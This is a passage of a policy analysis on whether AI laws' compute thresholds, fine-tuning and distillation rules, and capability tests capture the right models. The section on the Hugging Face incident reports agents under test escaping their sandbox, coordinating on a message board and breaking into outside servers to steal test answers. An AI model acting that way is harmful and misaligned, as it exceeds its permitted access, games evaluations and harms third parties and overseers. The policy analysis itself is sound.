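California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10^26 operations, expecting the most capable models to take more than that to train. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company had released that year were trained with less. Some of those models were among the most capable available. If he is right, California's SB 53 does not count them as frontier models.

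The threshold of 10^26 operations was always meant partly for future models. Pistillo and Villalobos knew of no model above it at the end of 2024, though around 20 were above 10^25. Legislators who copied the threshold from the 2023 executive order could reasonably expect leading models to grow past it. Some probably have, but at Anthropic, capability seems to have grown faster than compute.

McCandlish gave no totals for individual models, so "less than 10^26" could mean 9 × 10^25 or 2 × 10^25. He also did not explain what he had counted, which matters because SB 53 adds a developer's later fine-tuning to the original run. Suppose a company used 9 × 10^25 operations in its main training run and another 20 percent afterwards, the proportion that Erben and colleagues cite for DeepSeek's R1. The total would be

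1.2 × (9 × 10^25) = 1.08 × 10^26

and the model would be covered, although a company that counted only the main run would think it was not. Nothing suggests that McCandlish made this mistake, but the statement does not rule it out. Anthropic also wants Congress to adopt a lower threshold, so the disclosure helps its case. On the other hand, McCandlish was in a position to know the real figures, while outsiders can only estimate them.

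SB 53 still applies to Anthropic. One model above the threshold is enough to make a company a frontier developer, and if most of Anthropic's models were below it, presumably at least one was above. But the duty to publish information at release covers only the models above the threshold. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but SB 53 would let it stop doing so for models below the threshold.

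### The Hugging Face incident

Another case from 2026 at first looks like a second failure of the compute threshold. In July, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep them away from outside systems. They reached the internet and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

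The models were working as agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision, and were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test that OpenAI had given them. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported for the news site Mission Local that about 1,200 agents found a shared message board and 700 joined the attack.

SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director of the office, said at a hearing on 10 August the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The public learned of it because OpenAI and a group of outside investigators chose to publish the details.

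The hack could have fallen outside the law in three ways, and only the first involves the compute threshold. OpenAI might have trained the models with fewer than 10^26 operations. The law might not properly cover models that are still in testing. Or the event might not have been serious enough to count as a critical safety incident.

The evidence is strongest for the last of these. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) points out that three of them require someone to have already been injured or killed, and stealing test answers does not injure anyone. The fourth kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. A lawyer could argue that the OpenAI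 agents fitted this description, but the developer would be the first to judge how much the episode revealed about catastrophic risk.

Legislators chose the narrow wording deliberately. A California State Assembly analysis lists an amendment to the bill that limited certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". WilmerHale's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB-53)* (2025), a law firm's summary, is broader, including behaviour that "materially risks" death, serious injury or loss of control. Under that test, models loose on the internet would surely be reportable. Snow's answer fits the narrow reading much better.

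The reaction of Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, also suggests that the problem with SB 53 was something other than its compute threshold. Wiener told Pho that Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed the earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it. But SB 1047 used the same figure of 10^26 operations and added a minimum cost of $100 million, so if compute had kept the hack outside SB 53, it would also have kept the hack outside SB 1047.

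A model's stage of development may affect whether SB 53 covers it. In August, OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 before it passed, and Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI company to call for changes to the law.

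So the incident definition was very probably an obstacle, and the models' unreleased status may have been another. Without a training total for the two models, we can't rule out the compute threshold, but there is no evidence that it mattered. In the terms used earlier for designer drugs, this was a gap in definition, mainly of the event rather than the model.

California has since reconsidered the law's scope. In September, the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) cited AI agents that had worked, sometimes together, to defeat companies' security measures. The state's Government Operations Agency published a report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, in November. According to the Governor of California's press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency wants baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing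 at every stage from training to deployment, and wider incident reporting. Those changes would address all three possible obstacles, so they do not show which one was responsible in July.

If standards applied to "all AI companies," the compute threshold would presumably matter much less, though the state would still have to decide how much to require of small developers. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Marta Ziosi and others, lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape California's approach for years.

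### Better algorithms

Compute thresholds depend on scaling laws, which describe how a model's performance improves predictably as its developer adds compute, data and parameters. But each scaling law describes a particular way of building models. With a better training method, cleaner data or a more efficient architecture, the same compute produces a more capable model.

One can express this as an efficiency multiplier. If a new method needs only half the compute to reach a given level of ability, the multiplier is 2. Suppose, purely for illustration, that efficiency doubles every year. A level of ability that took 10^26 operations in 2024 would then take

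10^26 / 2^2 = 2.5 × 10^25

in 2026. A model at that level would be under the American threshold but still over the European one. By 2028 it would take about 6 × 10^24 and be under both. Nobody would have had to do anything to avoid the law. Companies want to spend less on training, and the threshold stays where it is.

The early draft of SB 1047 addressed this problem by testing whether a model performed similarly to the large models of 2024. As algorithms improved, a model would have needed less compute to meet that test. But the test created uncertainty, because developers would have had to predict how their models would compare with older ones on common benchmarks (standard tests of ability). The final bill used fixed numbers, which a state agency was to update from 2027. The EU's AI Act lists algorithmic improvement as a reason for the Commission to change its threshold.

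### More computation at the time of use

Training compute is also only part of the computation behind an answer. The rest is inference compute, which a finished model uses as it works. Developers can increase it by letting a model reason for longer, or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best attempt. Ansari (2026) adds in *Beyond Training* that a fairly modest model can become a powerful agent when a developer gives it tools and a lasting memory.

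Pistillo and Villalobos estimated how far inference compute can replace training compute. With 100 to 1,000 times the usual inference compute, a developer can typically get similar performance from about a hundredth of the training compute. In mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to 1,000,000 times more inference compute can reduce training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. They warn that these figures come from experiments designed for other purposes and indicate only the rough scale of the effect.

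Even a rough figure helps to show who might find the exchange worthwhile. Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion training tokens, which needs about 10^24 FLOP to train. Running it takes around two operations per parameter for each token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens costs

2 × (70 × 10^9) × 1,000 = 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP

With 1,000 times as much inference compute, the answer takes 1.4 × 10^17 FLOP. If the model then performs as well as one trained with 10^26 FLOP, the developer has avoided about 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP of training. That is enough compute for roughly 700 million such answers, ignoring the much smaller amount needed to run the larger model.

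A chatbot with a billion users could give 700 million answers within a week, so its developer would do better to train the larger model. A company that runs agents on its own research might never come close to that number, and neither would someone who needed a few thousand very good answers about one dangerous subject. The exchange is therefore most attractive for low-volume, difficult work, which carries some of the worst risks.

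The closest comparison in drug law is the original hemp limit, which restricted the concentration of THC but not the dose. A training threshold similarly limits the compute used to train a model but not how much someone runs it. OpenAI's 700 agents would have had the same total training compute as a single copy of the model, or as one copy of each if both models took part.

Ansari examined the EU AI Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary approach to frontier AI, and found that none attaches duties to inference compute. Such a law is conceivable. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, and 15 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses commercially. These methods work much less well if the company running the model is unwilling to cooperate, and Ansari considers none of them adequate against a highly capable state.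 They would also require monitoring what people ask, which raises privacy problems that counting training operations does not.

### A larger model built from a smaller one

A developer can also save compute through model expansion, which means adding parameters to a smaller trained model and continuing to train it. The larger model retains some of what the smaller one learned, so it needs less training than a model that starts from random weights. Fine-tuning and distillation reuse earlier work in other ways and raise separate legal questions.

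Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that expansion reduces training compute by 20 to 76 percent, again from experiments that were not designed to measure this. A model that would take 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train from scratch would then take between 2.9 × 10^25 and 9.6 × 10^25, which is below the American threshold.

At the upper end, coverage depends on whether the smaller model's own training counts. If that training took 10^25 operations, including it brings the total to 1.06 × 10^26, and the expanded model is covered. California would probably include it, because SB 53 counts material changes that a developer makes to an earlier model. At the lower end, the expanded model is not covered even with that training included, because the total is still less than 4 × 10^25.

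Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for the saving when they apply a threshold. In effect, a regulator would ask how much compute the model would have taken from scratch. This is sensible in principle, but the estimates are too wide for it to work well. For an expanded model that used 5 × 10^25 operations, the equivalent figure is

- 5 × 10^25 / 0.80 ≈ 6.3 × 10^25 with a 20 percent saving
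- 5 × 10^25 / 0.24 ≈ 2.1 × 10^26 with a 76 percent saving

The model falls outside SB 53 under the first result and well inside it under the second. A regulator would have to pick a number in between, and a developer with millions of dollars at stake would find an expert to dispute that number. Courts have faced similar disputes over whether molecules are "substantially similar."

### Is a first filter enough?

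The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that governments were relying too heavily on compute. As Ansari summarises the argument, the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable, and more compute does not always mean more risk. Many improvements add nothing to a model's training compute, so thresholds don't count them. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, quoted by Pistillo and Villalobos, argues that a threshold also encourages companies to get their models under it without making them safer. There is no sign that Anthropic tried to stay under the threshold, and it had good commercial reasons to use less compute anyway.

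Heim and Koessler give the usual reply, that a compute threshold is only a first filter. Ansari, though critical of thresholds, also accepts them as a useful initial screen. If the filter picks out a harmless model, a later evaluation can release it after the developer has lost some time and money, but nobody evaluates a dangerous model that the filter misses. A threshold used this way should therefore be low enough to include nearly everything worth examining, even if it also picks out a fair number of harmless models.

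By that standard, the reply works better for the EU than for the American states. The EU threshold is lower, and the Commission can exempt a model above it or designate one below it. No official can do either under SB 53. Heim and Koessler advised against relying on compute alone to set a model's safeguards, so their argument is a weak defence of SB 53.

In his 2024 message vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom described the central question as whether to regulate according to cost and computation or according to a system's actual risks. A year later he signed SB 53, which uses the same compute threshold of 10^26 operations.

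### The proposal to lower the line to 10^25

Anthropic has proposed a federal threshold of 10^25 operations for large developers, a tenth of the current American figure. This would match the EU's figure, so companies that already estimate their compute for the Commission could use largely the same calculation. It would also cover many of the models that McCandlish described, unless they used fewer than 10^25 operations, which the statement does not rule out.

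In October 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked what he called an "Anthropic-written" bill circulating in Congress. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes his view that some of its ideas might be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appealed for federal legislation, Sacks argued that rich laboratories can absorb the cost of compliance more easily than smaller rivals, so the rules could strengthen the companies they are meant to restrain, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*.

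Sacks put leading models at about 10^27 operations, 100 times the proposed threshold. His figure may be right for the very largest frontier models, but it is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's disclosure if it describes frontier models in general. If some frontier models take 10^27 operations and others take less than 10^26, a threshold based on the largest will miss the others.

The worry about smaller companies is better founded, because a compute threshold on its own would reach more of them over time. On the assumptions used earlier for Michigan's bill, 10^25 operations would cost about $44 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. If the price of computing halved every two years, the cost would fall to $11 million after four. Anthropic's limit to large developers is meant to keep smaller companies out, but its success depends on how the law defines "large" and whether that definition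 keeps up with the industry. The limit would also exempt a small company that built a dangerous model.

Lowering the threshold tenfold would delay the underlying problem without fixing it. If algorithms became twice as efficient every year, as in the earlier illustration, the gains would cancel the reduction in a little over three years. Someone would then have to lower the threshold again, which the FRONTIER Act would not let its regulator do. A lower threshold also would not by itself have made the Hugging Face attack reportable in California, because no one was hurt.

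## Does a fine-tuned or distilled version of a covered model stay covered?

A compute threshold is easiest to apply when one company trains one model from scratch, but many models are built by modifying existing ones. At the end of 2024, the website Hugging Face listed more than a million models, and Pistillo and Villalobos report that over 80,000 of them were modified versions of Meta's Llama.

Modifying a covered model raises the questions of whether the law still covers the result and whether the person who modified it now has legal duties. Drug law seldom needs to separate these questions, because a ban on a molecule binds anyone who makes or sells it. AI laws place duties on developers, so a modified model can stay within a law's definition even when the modifier has no duties, and in some cases nobody does.

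### Europe's one-third rule

The EU's AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its "provider", the Act's word for whoever develops a model and puts it on the market. The European Commission's guidelines state that this should happen only when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission again uses compute as the indicator, so an outsider becomes a provider if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

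For an original with 6 × 10^25 FLOP of training compute, the line is at

6 × 10^25 / 3 = 2 × 10^25 FLOP

A fine-tuning run of 10^24 FLOP uses only a sixtieth of the original model's training compute, so whoever runs it doesn't become a new provider. On the price assumptions used earlier for Michigan's bill, the run would still cost about $4.4 million, and one large enough to reach the threshold would cost about $89 million.

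The Commission chose a fraction because the same change takes more compute on a large model than on a small one. If the modifier retrains the whole model, the number of parameters cancels out in the usual formula for training compute, so the rule compares amounts of training data. Someone modifying a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would have to train it on more than 5 trillion further tokens to become a provider.

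If modifiers don't know how much compute the original model took and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. This is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for an original with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for other general-purpose models. For any model above the relevant threshold, this fallback is stricter because it is lower than a third of the compute actually used. In the example, someone who used 10^25 FLOP would be a provider if the original figure was unknown but not if it was known. Modifiers therefore have a good reason to ask the original developer for the figure, though the developer may have no reason to give it.

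A new provider's paperwork covers only the modification, including the data used for it. If the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, so the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the risks itself. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change.

The European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers will become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", and the guidelines acknowledge that few modifications currently meet the criterion. The rule is mainly for a future in which outsiders spend much more on modifying models.

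The fraction does not apply to the original developer. The Commission treats the model as the same model however that company changes it after the main training run begins, before or after release. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines, notes that the final version makes this explicit. A run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP on the model in the example would thus make an outsider a new provider, but would only extend the original company's existing duties. It can be unclear which of them made the change, since many companies let customers fine-tune a model online without giving them the weights. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding this.

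### Changes below the line

Most modifications will use less than a third of the compute used to train the original model. The modified version is then presumably still the same general-purpose model legally, but somebody has to keep its documentation and risk assessment up to date.

Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who is responsible. The law firm reads them as implying that the original provider stays responsible, even for changes made by someone else, unless the modifier sells the model under its own name. The Act does not oblige modifiers to tell the original provider what they have done, so Orrick advises providers to require this by contract. That is harder for open-weight developers, because they can lose the Act's exemptions for open-source models if their licence restricts modification too much.

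The guidelines also do not specify whether repeated small changes add up. Suppose three companies modify the model in turn, and each adds 30 percent to the compute behind the version it received. The total becomes

1.3^3 × (6 × 10^25) ≈ 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP

which is more than double the original, yet no single company has crossed the one-third line. Orrick advises companies to keep a running total of their own changes, which would help with one company's repeated changes but not with a chain of different ones.

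A related problem arises just below the threshold for systemic risk. Suppose a model was trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an outsider uses another 2.5 × 10^24 to modify it. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, enough for the presumption of systemic risk. The outsider used less than a third of the original compute, so it does not count as a provider under the indicator. The original developer stayed under 10^25 and may not know about the change. The Commission could still decide that the outsider is a provider, since one third is only an indicator, but the outsider would have had little warning. This can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

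### California's frontier developers

California's SB 53 defines "frontier model" and "frontier developer" separately, according to the California Department of Technology's page on reviewing the definitions. A model is a frontier model if its total training compute exceeds 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later material changes that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". A frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model and who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to pass that threshold.

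Suppose one company trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and a small firm fine-tunes it with 10^24. The modified version took 2.01 × 10^26 operations in total, so it is a frontier model on the most natural reading of SB 53. But the small firm used only 10^24 of those operations, so it is not a frontier developer and the law places no requirements on it.

A lawyer could argue instead that the original run should count toward the small firm, because the developer definition refers back to the model definition, which counts that run. This seems unlikely to succeed. The small firm did not use the computing power in the original run, and the argument would turn every hobbyist who fine-tunes a large open-weight model into a frontier developer. The exclusion of small modifiers also looks deliberate, because SB 53 directs the Department of Technology to keep the definition aimed at developers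 who are "themselves at the frontier of artificial intelligence development".

When two companies share the training, the definitions can produce a frontier model without a frontier developer. Suppose the first company uses 9 × 10^25 operations and the second adds 2 × 10^25. The total of 1.1 × 10^26 makes the finished model a frontier model, but neither company is a frontier developer because neither used 10^26 operations itself. Had one company done all the training, SB 53 would have applied to it. Legislators may not have intended this, and the department could recommend a correction in its first report.

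### The derivatives clause in SB 1047

California's vetoed SB 1047 dealt with modified models more directly. The final text, which appears in the California Legislature's *California Senate Bill SB1047 Compare Versions* (2024), had two categories for them:

- A model that someone made by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, was a new covered model. The person who did the fine-tuning became its developer.
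- A "covered model derivative" was a copy with less fine-tuning, an unmodified copy, a copy with other kinds of modification, or a copy combined with other software. The original developer remained responsible for taking reasonable care over these.

The original developer had to plan for modifications before training began. It had to describe in its safety protocol how it would test whether derivatives posed an unreasonable risk, and it had to be able to shut down derivatives under its control. The bill therefore kept a modified model covered and made someone answerable for it. This would have been a heavy responsibility for the developer of an open-weight model, who could not monitor or recall the copies.

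The bill also contained an apparent drafting mistake. The derivatives clause repeated the cost condition for new covered models, so read literally, a fine-tuned copy was a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. At the prices assumed earlier, that buys about 2.3 × 10^24 operations. A copy with cheaper fine-tuning would have been neither a new covered model nor a fine-tuned derivative, although it might still have qualified as a copy "combined with other software". A court might have ignored the cost condition, since the condition excluded the most common kind of modification.

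The table applies the three tests to an original model with 3 × 10^26 operations, assuming that the outsider knows this figure.

| Outsider's fine-tuning run | EU | SB 53 | SB 1047 (vetoed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | No new provider | Not a frontier developer | Probably meant to be a derivative, but too cheap on a literal reading |
| 5 × 10^25 | No new provider | Not a frontier developer | New covered model with a new developer |
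| 1.2 × 10^26 | New provider | Frontier developer | New covered model with a new developer |

SB 1047 set its fine-tuning threshold at a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, so it became stricter as models grew. The threshold was 30 percent of the original training compute for a model trained with 10^26 operations, close to the EU's fraction, but only 3 percent for one trained with 10^27. The bill also counted fine-tuning only if the original model was already covered. Pistillo and Villalobos noticed that a company could therefore have trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and fine-tuned it with another 3 × 10^25 without coming under the bill. SB 53 would count the compute from both the original training and the fine-tuning.

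### Why a distilled model can be small

A distilled model raises a different problem, because it does not have to contain any of the original's weights. Its small size reduces the compute needed for each training token. It can also learn more from each token, because a developer with full access to the original can train it to match the probability that the original gives to every possible next word, while ordinary training text shows only which word came next.

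Take a teacher with 400 billion parameters and more than 10^26 operations of training compute. A developer has it write a trillion tokens and trains a student with 8 billion parameters on them. Training the student takes

6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP

and producing the text takes

2 × (400 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^23 FLOP

Generating the training data with the teacher model takes about 17 times as much compute as training the student on it, and the two steps together take less than 1 percent of the compute used to train the teacher.

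The Commission counts compute differently for its two tiers. To decide whether the student is a general-purpose model, it counts only the compute that directly changed the student's parameters. That is 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, below the 10^23 indicator. To decide whether the student has systemic risk, it adds the compute used to produce training text that is not publicly available, including any text the developer threw away. This brings the total to about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a tenth of the threshold. Neither total includes the compute used to train the teacher.

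The Commission treats merged models the opposite way. If a developer averages the weights of two models that each took 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission counts the training behind both, and the total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP exceeds the threshold. The merger itself takes hardly any computation and may not produce a better model. The EU's count therefore includes the training behind copied weights but not the training behind copied abilities, which makes it a structural test of descent.

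In Europe, a model that a large developer distils from its own covered model may also be covered. The Commission mentions distillation when it explains why it interprets "model" broadly, and it treats the original provider's later development as part of the same model. A company that distils its flagship into a cheaper version could therefore have the same duties for both. An outsider who distilled the same flagship would have a good argument that the result was a new and much smaller model.

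SB 53 probably does not cover the student either. Its compute count includes compute used to change "a preceding foundation model", and a developer who trains a student from random weights has not changed the teacher. A company that trained both is already a frontier developer because of the teacher, but the student would not be a frontier model.

### New York's lost clause

New York briefly had a law that covered some distilled models because of the models they came from. According to A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the original RAISE Act applied to models above 10^26 operations that cost more than $100 million in compute, and to models that developers distilled from them. The act defined distillation as using a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with similar capabilities. A copy of the article on JD Supra adds that the clause applied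 only when the distilled model's compute cost exceeded $5 million.

The clause required the student to come from a covered teacher and to have "similar capabilities." That phrase could have produced the same disputes as "substantially similar" in the Analogue Act. A student might match its teacher in mathematics but do much worse in biology, and the definition gave no way to weigh one against the other.

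The $5 million minimum would have excluded many student models too. At the prices assumed earlier, training the student in the example would cost about $210,000. Adding the cost of the teacher's output would raise this to about $3.8 million, still below the minimum.

The distillation clause never took effect. According to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original law on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes to it, and those changes became law the following March. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) confirms that the changes removed the clause, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law leaves distilled models out. California's law had no such clause, and New York may have removed its own only to match California's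 definitions.

### Where the estimates come from

Pistillo and Villalobos estimated that fine-tuning starts to produce a detectable gain in general ability at about 14.4 percent of the original training compute. They rounded this up to 15 percent and proposed that American regulators count fine-tuning towards the compute threshold only above that level. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, they estimated that fine-tuning on that scale would cost about $15 million, so the rule would not burden small organisations.

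The figure does not come from fine-tuning experiments. Pistillo and Villalobos took it from the scaling law in the *Chinchilla* study of 2022, which measured how a model's prediction error falls as its developer increases the initial training. The error varied by about 1 percent for reasons unrelated to compute, so they looked for a fall of 2 percent, which would be unlikely to occur by chance. In their version of the scaling law, error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, so the compute must grow by a factor of

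0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4 percent. This is the point at which more of the same training becomes noticeable, but fine-tuning usually has different data and a narrower purpose, so it could make a noticeable difference much sooner or much later. The calculation also assumes that more training can remove all of the error, although some text is unpredictable. Allowing for that would raise the figure.

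Their estimate for distillation and similar ways of reusing a model is a saving of up to tenfold. It rests on a mixed collection of results:

- Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from OpenAI's models, took about a tenth of ChatGPT's compute.
- TinyBERT was 7.5 times smaller than its teacher, and DistilBERT was 40 percent smaller than the same teacher.
- MiniMA, a student of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, took a fiftieth of the compute.
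- Game-playing and similar agents with an experienced teacher matched agents trained from scratch in about a tenth of the steps.

Some of these numbers measure reductions in model size and others measure reductions in compute or training steps, and not all of the student models are as good as their teachers. In one set of results that Pistillo and Villalobos plot, the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60 percent less compute, a 2.5-fold reduction. Tenfold is better understood as a rough upper figure for planning than as a typical reduction at equal ability.

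They propose two remedies. The first is to lower the threshold tenfold for reused models, to 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the EU. The student in the earlier example, at 8.5 × 10^23 operations, would still be below both. The second is to cover every student whose teacher is above the threshold, regardless of the student's own compute. This would cover the student in the example if the regulator could identify its teacher.

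Later work gives these estimates little direct support. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the Commission's research centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) examined whether the compute used for a modification predicts how much the model's behaviour changes. They concluded that only experiments could establish such a link, and proposed a way to run them. Fine-tuning methods differ in efficiency, so the same amount of compute can change one model much more than another. Their criticism also applies to the Commission's one-third rule, which rests on an "expectation" that a modification of that size will matter.

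DeepSeek's R1 is an awkward case for the one-third rule. Its reasoning skills came from later training estimated at about 20 percent of the original compute, which is above Pistillo and Villalobos's 15 percent but well below a third. If an outsider had done that training on DeepSeek's model, the Commission's indicator would not have made the outsider a provider.

### Measuring the change itself

Pacchiardi and colleagues would rather compare how the two models behave. One method they describe gives both models the same multiple-choice questions and calculates how far their answers agree beyond what chance would produce:

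score = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is the agreement between two independent models with the same accuracy. If the observed agreement is 0.9 and the expected agreement is 0.5, the score is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. A score of 1 means the models always give the same answers with complete confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than independent models would.

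This is a behavioural counterpart of the Tanimoto coefficient for molecules and has the same weaknesses. Somebody has to choose the questions and decide how low a score makes a model "new". Pacchiardi and colleagues say there is no objective cut-off and leave the choice to policymakers. A model that has acquired one dangerous skill might also score close to 1 on a general test, because nearly all its other answers would be the same. Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer to compare broad profiles of what each model can do, but these also need a cut-off.

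### Whether small changes matter

Defenders of generous limits for modifiers usually argue that small modifications rarely add general ability, and there is good evidence for this. Pistillo and Villalobos cite studies of models' inner workings which found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens or redirects existing abilities. A regulator who tried to supervise 80,000 versions of Llama would spend most of the time on models no more capable than the original.

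Pistillo and Villalobos themselves mention an exception, a method of further training that greatly improved a language model's performance on practical tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute. For the model trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP, that would be at most 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thirtieth of the amount that would make an outsider a provider. Fine-tuning can also greatly improve a model in a narrow field while barely changing its general ability, and a person who wants help with one dangerous task needs only the narrow skill.

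Pacchiardi and colleagues stress that adding skills or knowledge to a model is much harder than removing them. If a model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is also much easier to remove than to add, someone could make the model more dangerous with a small change that doesn't make it more capable.

The defence is also about whether a modified model can do more than the original. But if the original was covered for its abilities, a copy with the same abilities deserves the same attention, even if the modifier added none. A student who fine-tunes a model to write poetry should have only light duties, because demanding a full risk assessment would be unreasonable, but someone should still be responsible for the copy.

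## Would a capability test catch what a compute test misses?

A capability test covers a model based on what it can do, regardless of how it was made. In principle, it covers an efficient model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, a small model trained on a large one's outputs, and a lightly fine-tuned copy, much as Britain's ban on substances with psychoactive effects covers new molecules. The European Union, the Biden administration and California's legislature have all drafted such tests, but in practice each relied on compute to identify the models.

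### Measuring against rivals or against harm

The EU AI Act's systemic-risk tier covers models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that rival those of the most advanced models. Pistillo and Villalobos describe two ways to establish that a model has them, one of which is through "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks". The Act specifies no benchmark or pass mark, which is probably why classification depends mostly on the 10^25 FLOP presumption.

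The other is a decision by the European Commission, which has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time and energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- results on benchmarks and other evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without extra training, how well it learns new ones, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
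- its reach in the European market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access
- the number of registered end users

Parameters, data and compute describe how a developer built the model, and the user counts describe how popular it is. Only the item on benchmarks and evaluations directly concerns ability. The mix is defensible, since a flaw in a popular model harms more people, but the Annex assigns no weights to the criteria, so a developer cannot work out in advance whether its model qualifies. A draft AI law that Chinese scholars proposed in 2024 has a similar mix. Pistillo and Villalobos quote it as covering foundation models that reach "a certain level" in measures such as compute, parameters or scale of use.

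President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, judged models by the harm they could do. Its definition of a "dual-use foundation model" gave three examples of a serious risk: making it much easier for non-experts to develop weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, and escaping human control through deception. This test is more stable than the EU's, which compares models with each other. If next year's models are twice as good at hacking, this year's will no longer be among the most advanced, but they will still be able to carry out the same attacks.

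The order never really applied the test. It told the Secretary of Commerce to define within 90 days "the set of technical conditions" that would trigger reporting. Until then, the reporting duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. As far as Pistillo and Villalobos knew, this interim rule had not covered any model by the end of 2024.

### An analogue clause for models

AI law came closest to an analogue clause in the early draft of California's SB 1047, dated 16 May 2024. The draft tested for "similar or greater performance" measured against the large models of 2024, wording that closely resembles the Analogue Act's "substantially similar to or greater than".

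A developer would have had to estimate how a 2024 model trained with more than 10^26 operations would score on common benchmarks, and how its own model would score once finished. The first estimate was difficult because nobody knew of such a model at the time. It is as if the Analogue Act had required chemists to compare a powder with a drug that nobody had yet made. The draft also did not specify how close the scores had to be to count as similar.

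The clause would very probably have covered the 2026 Claude models that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. It would also have covered many models some way behind the leaders. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese open-weight model was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. A model at that level almost certainly outperforms anything a developer could have made with 10^26 operations in 2024. As training methods improved, the clause would eventually have covered small companies' models.

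That is probably why legislators dropped it, judging by what they replaced it with. A company can check the final bill's compute and cost thresholds against its own budget without forecasting a benchmark score. The cost threshold also excludes the small developers that the draft would gradually have covered.

### One model, two products

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model, in November 2026. Fable is generally available with strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations working in those fields have to apply for access to Mythos. A structural test cannot distinguish the two because they have the same architecture, weights and training compute.

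A capability test can catch what a compute test misses if testers use each product as customers receive it, because safeguards can greatly change the results. Anthropic describes the earlier Mythos 5 and Fable 5 as "two configurations" of one model. Fable 5 has classifiers that detect requests about cyberattacks and hand them to an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. In Anthropic's cyber tests, Fable 5 therefore performed about as well as Opus 4.8, while Mythos 5 scored far higher.

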